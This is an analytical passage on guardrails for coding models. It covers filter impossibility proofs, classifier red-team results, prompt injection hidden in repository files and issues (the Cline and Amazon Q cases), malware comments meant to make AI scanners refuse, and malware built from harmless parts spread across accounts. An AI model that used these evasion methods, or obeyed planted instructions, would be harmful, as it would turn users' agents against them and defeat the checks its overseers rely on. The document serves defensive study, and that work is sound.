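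Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and that the user can reverse the rewriting. Any permitted text could then be a rewritten forbidden one, because some reversible rule turns one into the other. They require a filter to block every text that its recipient can turn back into a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer, and doesn't know which rules the recipient has, can meet this requirement only by blocking everything. The only other consistent policy is to allow everything.

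The conclusion depends heavily on treating a possible disguise as a real one. A soup recipe could stand for almost anything under some rule, but that is no reason to suspect it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an actual attacker would usually have to choose a rule without knowing which outputs the filter permits, and that models don't always follow complicated rewriting instructions correctly. The second point is less reassuring now, because models have become much better at following instructions since 2023. Amer and colleagues explain that their own work still allows exact filters for outputs of limited length because they take the forbidden texts as a fixed set, whereas in the earlier argument the set depends on what the recipient can decode.

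Two exceptions in the 2023 paper matter more for guardrail design. The argument about disguised answers does not cover filters that read the prompt and the answer together, because the prompt may contain the rule for the disguise. The team also left out filters that use a model's internal activity, though they doubted that such filters could offer guarantees. Both kinds are now in use, but the paper's other main objection still applies to them, which is that someone can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them later.

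A filter has to be fast and cheap to run, so developers usually give it far less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The filter may query the model during training but has no access to its internals. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some problems take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them in parallel.

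Their result on answers covers even filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to measure, so checking whether an answer is harmful may take far more computing power than either the model or the filter has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this assumption is necessary, because if harm were easy to compute, the computation would itself be a filter. The result is therefore relevant to harms that appear only in the long run, and much less so to a program whose purpose is clear from a quick reading.

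The obvious objection to the proof is that its model is artificial. The closest thing to a published discussion of this is *Lecture 18*, notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) on a lecture by Gluch, who co-wrote the paper. According to the notes, the theorem does not imply that a given deployed model is open to attack. It starts with an honest model and constructs a malicious one around it, so it rules out a general defence against such a pair of model and attacker, but does not rule out a defence for a fixed model that its developer trained honestly.

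The original paper defends the relevance of the result by noting that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. That argument is fair for regulators who have to check models they cannot inspect, but weaker for a company that trained both the model and the filter and can test them together.

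The assumption about computing power, at least, is realistic. The 2026 version cites Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) also treats fast, shallow checks as a structural feature of these systems. Activation probes do not meet the other condition, because they read the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to those internals, but they do not prove that such access is enough.

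### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's January 2026 guardrails use both exceptions. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could get past the company's earlier classifiers by spreading a harmful request through a larger body of text, such as a codebase, or by having the model disguise its answer. The earlier system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The answer classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss a disguise explained only in the prompt.

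The exchange classifier replaced both. It first scores the prompt alone, as before. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with everything that came earlier, and it can stop the answer partway. This also helps with scattered requests, because the model often has to put the pieces back together to respond, and the result resembles disguises that the classifier has learned to block. The developers ran their existing prompt classifier on the whole exchange, without any special training.

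Testers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is a little under half the rate. But at the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so chance could explain much of the difference. The worst attacks also took longer to find. Four attacks on the earlier system worked for all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

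This protection used 50% more computing than the earlier system. To reduce that, the team put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. The small classifier screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Since a flag leads only to a second check, the small classifier can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. Together with newer models and other efficiencies, this cut the exchange classifier's computing by a factor of 5.4. Paid testers found no attack that got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts working outside the testing programme found universal attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

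In the final design an activation probe does the first screening. Instead of averaging over the whole text or taking the highest single score, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens. With *w*, *x* and *b* as in the simple probe described earlier, the smoothed score at token *t* is

z(*t*) = average of (*w*·*x* + *b*) over tokens *t* − 15 to *t*

Training was also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A dangerous exchange may open with the same harmless paragraph as a safe one. If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring that opening as harmless. The team therefore weighted each token in proportion to e raised to the power z(*t*), so that training concentrates on the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. High scores in harmless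 exchanges also get a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid these false alarms.

On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

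| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The biggest improvement in the last row is the cost, which is about an eighth of the cascade's. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too few to show that the final design is safer than the cascade, but it was at least not obviously worse.

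An attacker who uses disguise to get past the guardrail may also receive a much worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% when the questions and answers went through one kind of disguise, and to 49% with another. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

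All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks, which limits how far the results apply to code. A question about nerve agents stands out when someone scatters it through a program, because few programs involve nerve agents. But a request for malicious code may share its vocabulary and structure with the surrounding files. The low refusal rates also depend on ordinary users rarely asking about such weapons, whereas developers often ask for help with debugging. After Anthropic trained a classifier to stop the "fix this code" technique, it acknowledged more false alarms during debugging.

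An exchange classifier helps most when the prompt contains the information needed to understand the answer. With code, that information may be outside the conversation, in a settings file or on the server where the program will run. The fall in scores comes from multiple-choice science questions, so it does not measure how well a model can write working software while disguising it.

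## Instructions hidden in the code a model reads

A person can misdirect a coding agent without talking to it, by leaving text where the agent will read it. This makes code a problem for guardrails even when the user is honest and the program does what it appears to do.

Developers keep most software in repositories, shared folders that also record every change. A repository holds source code and its comments, documentation and configuration files. The site that hosts it usually has a list of issues, which are bug reports and requests that the public can post. When an agent works on the project, the model can read all of this, and any of it can affect what the model does next.

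### How a repository becomes a source of instructions

An agent begins by joining several texts end to end. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents through repositories, writes the result as

initial prompt = system prompt + project rules + user's request

Before choosing each action, the model reads the developer's system prompt, the contents of each file the agent has opened, and the output of each command it has run. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, an article from the security company ESET, points out that today's models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

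Developers put instructions for coding agents in their repositories on purpose, so treating the whole repository as data would avoid the problem but also discard instructions the agent should follow. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found at least one of these files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) notes that an attacker who can change such a file can get instructions to the model without being part of the developer's request. Agents also need to follow some instructions that weren't written for them. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps in the README, the project's introductory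 document.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads, to redirect it from its user's task. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a harmful request. Checking who the user is helps with dual-use requests but does little here, because an agent working for a verified security professional can read the same planted text as any other. The planted instruction may also be to do something that no misuse policy forbids, such as installing a common package or deleting a folder, which does harm because the user didn't ask for it.

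### Why an instruction is not a warning sign

In Zarzycki's census, 98.2% of projects with agent files gave at least one rule, and 77.8% prohibited something. About three-quarters of the directives came with no reason, so a detector that looked for unexplained orders to an AI would flag nearly all of these projects. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, the notes that record each change, 7.5% forbid crediting the AI. This is an ordinary rule, but out of context it could look like an attempt to hide what the agent did. These shares are approximate because language models classified the statements, and they agreed with a human reviewer only 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

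Existing detectors struggle with rule files. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested five detectors on 100 harmless rule files from public repositories and on copies with a planted instruction. The detector that caught the most attacks, a language model prompted to look for injections, missed 20% of them and flagged 34% of the harmless files. The detector with the fewest false alarms flagged only 3% of the harmless files but missed every attack. An activation probe did better overall, missing 21% of the attacks and flagging 11% of the harmless files.

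*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that scanners based on simple patterns also frequently flagged harmless installation guides, which naturally contain commands to run. Formatting alone can set off a detector. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that a detector called PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README passages, many of them full of tables, badges and links. Removing the markup cut this to 5.6%. Extra training on harmless examples also helps, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that it mainly removes false alarms on text resembling those examples. Most false alarms on security-related prompts from public collections remain.

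A more useful test is whether following the text would take the agent away from the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a rounding error in a project's invoice code, and the project's guide for contributors says, "Coding agents must run the full test suite before finishing." A detector that sees only that sentence might well flag it, because it is an unexplained order to AI agents and obeying it means running a lot of code. But it looks ordinary next to the user's request, since the tests will show whether the correction works and the user would probably have wanted them anyway. About half of the projects with agent files in Zarzycki's census ask for a check of this kind before the agent declares its work done.

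The same sentence can call for a different decision in another context. If the user wanted only an explanation of the invoice code, running the tests would waste some time. If the agent found the sentence in an outside library's documentation, the instruction would be meant for people working on that library, and following it could mean running a stranger's code for no benefit. A detector therefore needs both the source of the text and the user's request. Even with both, the sentence doesn't show what the tests do, and someone may have tampered with them.

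*AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector that works this way. It sorts text into instructions that fit the user's task, instructions that depart from it, and text with no instructions. It does this using the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly one part of a text influences the processing of another. In its developers' own tests, both error rates were close to zero.

### Cases from Cline and Amazon Q

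The makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used an AI system to sort the issues people posted on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that security researcher Adnan Khan had found a way for attackers to steal the project's authentication tokens through prompt injection. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Khan published the finding on February 9, 2026, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable system the same day. But *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* reports that they left a credential for publishing Cline's command-line tool active.

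On February 17 someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. According to GitLab's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was that installing this version also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless open-source package. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reported roughly 4,000 downloads in about eight hours. The maintainers withdrew the release, published a clean one, revoked the credential and changed how they authenticate new releases. It was unclear who had done it or why, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News judged the overall impact low.

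A malware classifier would have found no malware in OpenClaw. The problem was that Cline's users had not asked for it. The harm also depended on what the agent could access. Sorting bug reports doesn't require access that could lead to credentials for publishing, and without that access a successful injection would have done much less.

In July 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, made a change of this kind to its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. According to its advisory (AWS, 2025), certain commands could run without a person's confirmation after the assistant had read a malicious file or a developer had accepted a suggestion shaped by prompt injection. The updated versions require a person to confirm those commands. This works even if nobody recognises the injection, but it depends on people reading what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of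 permission requests.

### When a refusal hides malware

Attackers can also plant text to set off a guardrail. Many security teams now use language models to look for malware in files. In September 2026 ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install further malware, and one of its comments contained an unrelated request of a kind that language models refuse. The comment had no effect when the script ran. ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious code.

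ESET described this as an attempt and did not name any scanner that it had stopped. But *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (David Cohen, 2026) reports tests at the security company JFrog in which some guardrails replaced an analysis with a refusal, even though the analysis was already identifying the malware.

Refusing a dangerous request is usually right for a chatbot, but in a malware scanner a refusal can amount to a false negative, depending on how the surrounding software handles it. Suppose a company scans 1,000 packages before installing them, and the model clears 990, reports 4 as malicious and refuses to analyse 6. If the software blocks only the packages reported as malicious, it will install the six unexamined ones. Those six may well be riskier than average, since attackers have a reason to provoke refusals. A detection rate calculated only from completed analyses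 would not reflect this failure.

WeLiveSecurity advises organisations to find out what their AI tool inspects, where it fits in the decision process, and what happens when it refuses. It says that no model should decide alone that code is safe, that other detection methods, other models and people should check the model's conclusions, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, similarly told Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, that methods such as behavioural analysis and sandboxing may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex AI models. ESET sells security products, so it has an interest in recommending several layers of defence. The advice on missing answers is still sound, and following it adds little work where refusals are rare. But a refusal doesn't prove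 that a file is malicious, because harmless software can contain text on forbidden subjects.

### Scanning what an agent reads

Detectors are the easiest defence against prompt injection to add because they require no change to the model or the agent. Claude Code uses one in auto mode, where classifiers approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before the agent receives them. If the content looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and focus on what the user asked for. The agent still receives the content, so a false alarm about a README doesn't have to stop the work.

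Blocking suspicious content is much more disruptive, because an agent reads many things during one task. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* harmless items is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 100 files has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Liu's results show the same effect. In one test, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless items. Tasks involved three or four items each on average, so these false alarms would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

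Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking work, τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA covers email, tables and code repair. For harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task without a language model and recorded what they returned. Liu then planted instructions in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled any result that changed as injected. The table covers five of the detectors. Its last three columns show the share of injections each one caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless items.

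| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo items flagged at default setting | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
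| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard did so well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 inputs from that benchmark, though not the particular attacks in the test. It had also trained on most of the attacks used on τ-bench, but as short prompts, and it caught them inside tool outputs no more often than attacks it had never seen. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and it led both agent benchmarks without having seen their attacks. A detector for coding agents probably needs training on repositories for the same reason.

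Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request with each item and asked whether the item was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, again at a 1% false positive rate. Horizon-Labs did better without seeing the request, which may be because bank records and product lists rarely contain instructions, so finding one is good evidence of an attack. An instruction in a repository is much weaker evidence, so knowing the user's task should matter more there. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on how well the detectors would do against an attacker who adapted to them.

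Another approach is to clean the code before the model reads it. *CodeSentinel* (2026) uses the code's syntax to find and alter suspicious parts. It reports fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness on harmless code. It also reports that the method doesn't yet fully handle attacks spread across many files, or agents that work over long sessions.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the approver

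Auto mode's second defence limits what the classifier that approves actions can see. Anthropic removes everything the agent has read, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. An instruction in a file therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and the defence doesn't depend on recognising planted text. If the agent obeys the instruction and tries to send a private file to a stranger, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this. In the invoice example, the classifier could approve running the tests because they fit the user's request, without seeing the note to contributors.

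The classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages or tool outputs, so it can't check where the agent got its information. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier found in a search result from one the agent made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection. It also found that adding the messages and outputs made the classifier worse at catching cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions.

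Anthropic argues that getting past both the probe and the classifier is much harder than getting past either alone. That is plausible, since the planted text would have to escape detection and then lead the agent to take an action that looks reasonable to a classifier that hasn't read the text. But Anthropic's published tests cover ordinary work, actions that went beyond what users wanted, and simulated data theft. They include no figures for how often the probe detects planted text or how often injections get past both layers.

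Some designs also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans the work. They don't rely on recognising an injection, so the error rates of detectors don't apply to them. This separation is harder for coding than for a task such as paying a bill, because an agent often has to read the code to decide what to do next. An error message in one file may determine which file it opens, and a comment there may explain why the obvious repair would be wrong. Keeping all such text from the planner would make a coding agent much less useful, whereas a sandbox can limit the damage from an injection while still letting the agent read the code.

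## Requests for malware, whole or in parts

Users can also ask a model for something harmful themselves. In programming, the plainest example is a request for malware. Malware is software that acts on a computer, its data or its users without the consent of the people entitled to give it, and that harms those people. Software must meet both conditions to count as malware. OpenClaw reached Cline's users without their consent, but few people would call a harmless package malware. A program that wipes disks is destructive, but it isn't malware when a company runs it on its own old laptops before recycling them.

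Ordinary software does most of what malware does, so a definition of malware based on function alone includes too much. Cohen's definition of a virus, for example, included compilers.

| Shared function | Ordinary program | Malicious program | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a computer from somewhere else | Remote administration tool that a help desk uses | Remote-access trojan, which gives an intruder control | Whether the owner agreed to the connection |
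| Encrypts files so that nobody can read them without a key | Disk encryption | Ransomware | Who holds the key, and whether the owner chose to encrypt |
| Records what someone does on a device | Monitoring software for company laptops | Spyware | Whether the user knows, and whether the installer has the right to watch |

Nothing in the last column has to appear in the program's text. Still, a program that hides from its user, resists removal or switches off security software deserves more suspicion than one that only encrypts files. But a company may hide its monitoring software from staff, and antivirus products resist removal so that malware can't disable them. People can also disagree about consent even when they all know the facts. For example, someone who buys a phone for a partner may own the phone, but tracking software on it spies on the partner.

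### A working program or an explanation

Some requests about malware are for a working program, and others are for knowledge, such as how ransomware spreads through an office network. Students, journalists and network defenders can all use an explanation, and an attacker who reads it still has to build something. Coding agents have made that step easier because they can turn a detailed description into software, but an attacker who is given a working program can skip it altogether.

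Two papers from May 2026 base their tests of models on this distinction. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) starts from four public prompt collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse. RMCBench supplied 473 requests for malicious code. MalwareBench supplied 320 handwritten requests, but not the jailbreak versions that its developers had made from them. CySecBench holds 12,662 cybersecurity prompts written by language models, which were filtered to the 1,820 with phrases ordering the model to write code. AdvBench's 520 prompts cover fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware.

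Five language models from five companies classified each of the 3,133 prompts, by majority vote, as a request for code or for knowledge. They classified 1,618 as requests for code, and the 1,554 of those that passed a final quality check became the prompt bank. Young and Moody also kept 388 requests for knowledge, all from AdvBench, as a comparison set.

To measure how well the judges agreed, they used Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

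κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of judges that gave a prompt the same label, averaged over all prompts. *P*ₑ is the share that would match if the judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The panel's κ was 0.876 on the 2,488 prompts for which all five judges returned a valid label.

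The second paper, *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), doubled the pool to 6,675 prompts. It added 1,995 ASTRA prompts that present attacks as legitimate professional work, 1,377 innocent-looking programming requests from Scam2Prompt, 160 RedCode requests aimed at coding agents, and 10 JailbreakBench prompts. A different panel of five models then labelled the whole pool. A majority classed 4,748 prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, and the panel reached no majority on the other four. Pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time, where chance would have given about 59%, so κ was 0.767. This was lower than in the first paper, partly because the prompts were harder and partly because one judge, Nvidia's Nemotron, dissented. Without Nemotron, κ would have been 0.832.

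The two panels' results matched on 94.45% of the prompts that both labelled. Young and Moody take this as evidence that the distinction is real and not a product of particular judges. The evidence is good, though a little weaker than they suggest. They write that the panels had no judge in common, but both lists include Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next and a version of Zhipu AI's GLM-5. No people labelled a sample for comparison, so the figures show that language models draw the line consistently, but not whether security professionals would draw it in the same place. The first paper also reports a majority on every prompt, while the second counts 98 of the same prompts as undecided. This is probably because two of the original judges returned errors on 98 prompts, which left some of those prompts short of the three votes that the rule required.

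A guardrail also interfered with the labelling. The service that hosted one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, repeatedly blocked 123 prompts, although Young and Moody were asking only for a one-word label. Of these, 115 came from AdvBench and made up 22% of that collection. The filter apparently reacted to the harmful request inside the question, even though the judge was only being asked to label it.

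### Why one refusal rate misleads

Researchers often sum up a model's behaviour as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. The labels in the second panel show how much the sets of requests used to measure these rates differ.

| Collection | Requests for code | Requests for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,993 | 2 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 | 406 |
| CySecBench (filtered) | 702 | 1,118 |
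| RMCBench | 473 | 0 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 |
| JailbreakBench (coding part) | 6 | 4 |

If a share *c* of a collection asks for code, the overall rate is

refusal rate = *c* × (rate on code) + (1 − *c*) × (rate on knowledge)

A hypothetical model that refuses 40% of requests for code and 95% of requests for knowledge would score 40% on RMCBench, about 74% on the filtered CySecBench and about 82% on AdvBench, without any change in its behaviour. Two very different models can also get the same score. If half the requests are for code and half are for knowledge, a model that refuses 90% of code requests and 50% of knowledge requests scores 70%. A model with those rates reversed also scores 70%, but it writes far more malware.

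Neither prompt-bank paper reports how often particular models comply. A companion review, Young and Moody's *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), cites their unpublished test of thirteen models specialised in programming. Every model refused requests for knowledge more often than requests for code, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. If a working program is more dangerous than an explanation, the models should be refusing code more often. But the knowledge requests come from AdvBench, so some of the gap may be due to their subject matter, since a model could refuse advice about weapons more readily than malware, whatever form the answer takes.

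Requests for code also differ from one another. In the original 2024 test of RMCBench, eleven models refused 40.36% of requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to work on. The overall refusal rate of 28.71% hides this difference. The prompts in Scam2Prompt state no harmful aim, and the right response to them is clean code. Young and Moody's judges labelled prompts by the form of answer requested, so a model shouldn't refuse every prompt in their code bank.

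Someone also has to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections and found none that reported a standard measure of agreement on those decisions. MalwareBench did compare its automated judge with human labels, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

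### Ordinary parts of a harmful program

A photo backup program reads files, encrypts them and sends them over a network, and each of those functions has its own libraries and tutorials. Malware needs many of the same functions, so a request for one of them is weak evidence of what the finished program will do. A guardrail that screens requests one at a time may fail to detect the harmful program they add up to. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty for coding agents that have to refuse harmful work.

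OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. The models refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator obtained separate components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI noted that the components were not malicious in themselves. It connected the accounts to criminal groups after seeing them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. The operator also kept returning to the same code across conversations, which suggested a continuing project.

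OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the wider report that contained this case, also covers a set of Korean-language accounts that divided the work further. Each account seemed to keep to one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network, so someone who read everything in one account would have seen only part of the work. OpenAI noticed that the activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had already described. In a third case, involving Chinese-language accounts, at least one email address used to register with ChatGPT was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. A classifier that reads prompts does not have access to any of this evidence.

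OpenAI found no sign that its models had given any of these groups abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. The uplift from the parts was therefore probably small in 2025, although models have become much better at programming since then.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. About two-thirds, 560 accounts, had used Claude for malware development, a category broad enough to include custom scripts and automated account management, which honest developers also want. Anthropic labelled the accounts from summaries of their activity, so a script could count as malware development partly because of what else the account had done. The sample leaves out banned accounts with too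 little detail to classify and accounts that Anthropic never found, so the two-thirds figure doesn't describe misuse in general.

Even a full list of an account's techniques didn't identify the most dangerous users. Anthropic classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, and the median account used 16 techniques. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 used 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar range, but this group received the maximum risk score of 100 because it had built software around Claude Code that linked the stages of an attack and carried them out with little human involvement.

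Malware may be easier to recognise as a whole when someone builds it with an agent. A person can ask a chatbot for each component separately, but an agent works inside a project that contains the other components too. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. No single step has to look alarming, since developers also revise programs that antivirus software flags by mistake, but the repeated cycle is hard to explain innocently. Anthropic still found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, so a visible pattern did not guarantee that anyone would stop it early.

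All the cyber cases in that report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them. But Fable 5 had been available for only about two months when the review period ended in August 2026, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that its stricter guardrails work.

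Models have produced whole malicious programs as well as parts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case of AI-generated ransomware sold as a service. Nobody knows how much of the malware in circulation was generated by AI. OpenAI couldn't verify what the Russian-speaking operator did outside ChatGPT, and analysts who find malware often can't tell who or what wrote it. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that malicious scripts sometimes have uniform, tidy comments that suggest a language model, but that converting source code into a finished program removes the comments. Kaye had not knowingly analysed any malware written entirely by AI in that job.

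### Monitoring sessions and accounts

The obvious reply is to judge more than one request at a time. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour, not isolated interactions, because many of the requests it finds in malicious accounts could equally be innocent. A guardrail can add up evidence that is too weak to act on by itself. If each request is *L* times as likely to come from a malware author as from another developer, and the requests are independent, then after *n* requests

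odds of malware = starting odds × *L*ⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 10,000 is writing malware and that *L* is 2. A single request raises the probability that a user is writing malware to about 0.02%, far too low to justify a block. Ten requests raise it to about 9%, and fourteen to about 62%.

Real requests are not independent, though. Someone writing a password manager will probably ask about encryption, browser storage and the clipboard within the same week, because the project needs all three. After the first two requests, the third adds little evidence of malware. A guardrail that treated each request as fresh evidence would wrongly flag, with high confidence, the developers whose legitimate work most resembles malware.

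Seeing more context also helps only if the model or monitor connects the parts. Young and Moody's review describes MOCHA, a 2025 benchmark that spread malicious programming goals over several turns of one conversation. Across twenty models, this produced gaps in refusal rates of up to 54.1 points, even though the models could read the earlier turns. The benchmark's developers then trained models on similar examples, which raised refusal rates by up to 32.4% on other tests without making the models worse at ordinary programming. This suggests that developers can train models to recognise a harmful request when all its parts are in one conversation.

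The self-assessment method that Zhang and colleagues tested on Claude also scores whole conversations, so its detection rates don't show whether it would catch a malicious program split across ten conversations that each deserve a low score. Threat reports don't show this either, because they describe the accounts that providers found and don't count the ones they missed.

An attacker can also spread work over several accounts, as the Korean-language group did, or over several companies. The Chinese-language group in OpenAI's 2025 report had looked into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. When work is split between companies, no provider sees all of it, however well it monitors its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic both share technical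 evidence with partners. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists such partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse, along with its own detection tools and enforcement staff.

Connecting requests across time and accounts reduces privacy, mostly for people who have done nothing wrong. To connect requests made weeks apart, a provider has to keep them, along with any unpublished code, customer records or passwords that developers pasted in. With the 30-day retention that Anthropic applies to Fable 5, a provider would miss connections in a slower project, while a longer period would leave more material for a thief to steal or a court to demand. Linking accounts means comparing registration details and hours of activity for ordinary users too. A provider can limit the intrusion by having automated systems search first and letting people read only what those systems flag,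 but people will still have to read the false alarms.

### Removing the ability instead

Screening leaves the ability to attack in the model and tries to control who can use it. A developer can also try to stop the model from learning to attack. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

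The overlap with ordinary software probably explains much of this. A model that has learned from legitimate projects to handle files, networks and encryption, and to reason about how programs fail, can work out a good deal of what the missing material would have taught it. Removing more material would weaken the programming skills that customers pay for. The figures also come from a test of hacking, which overlaps with writing malware but isn't the same task.

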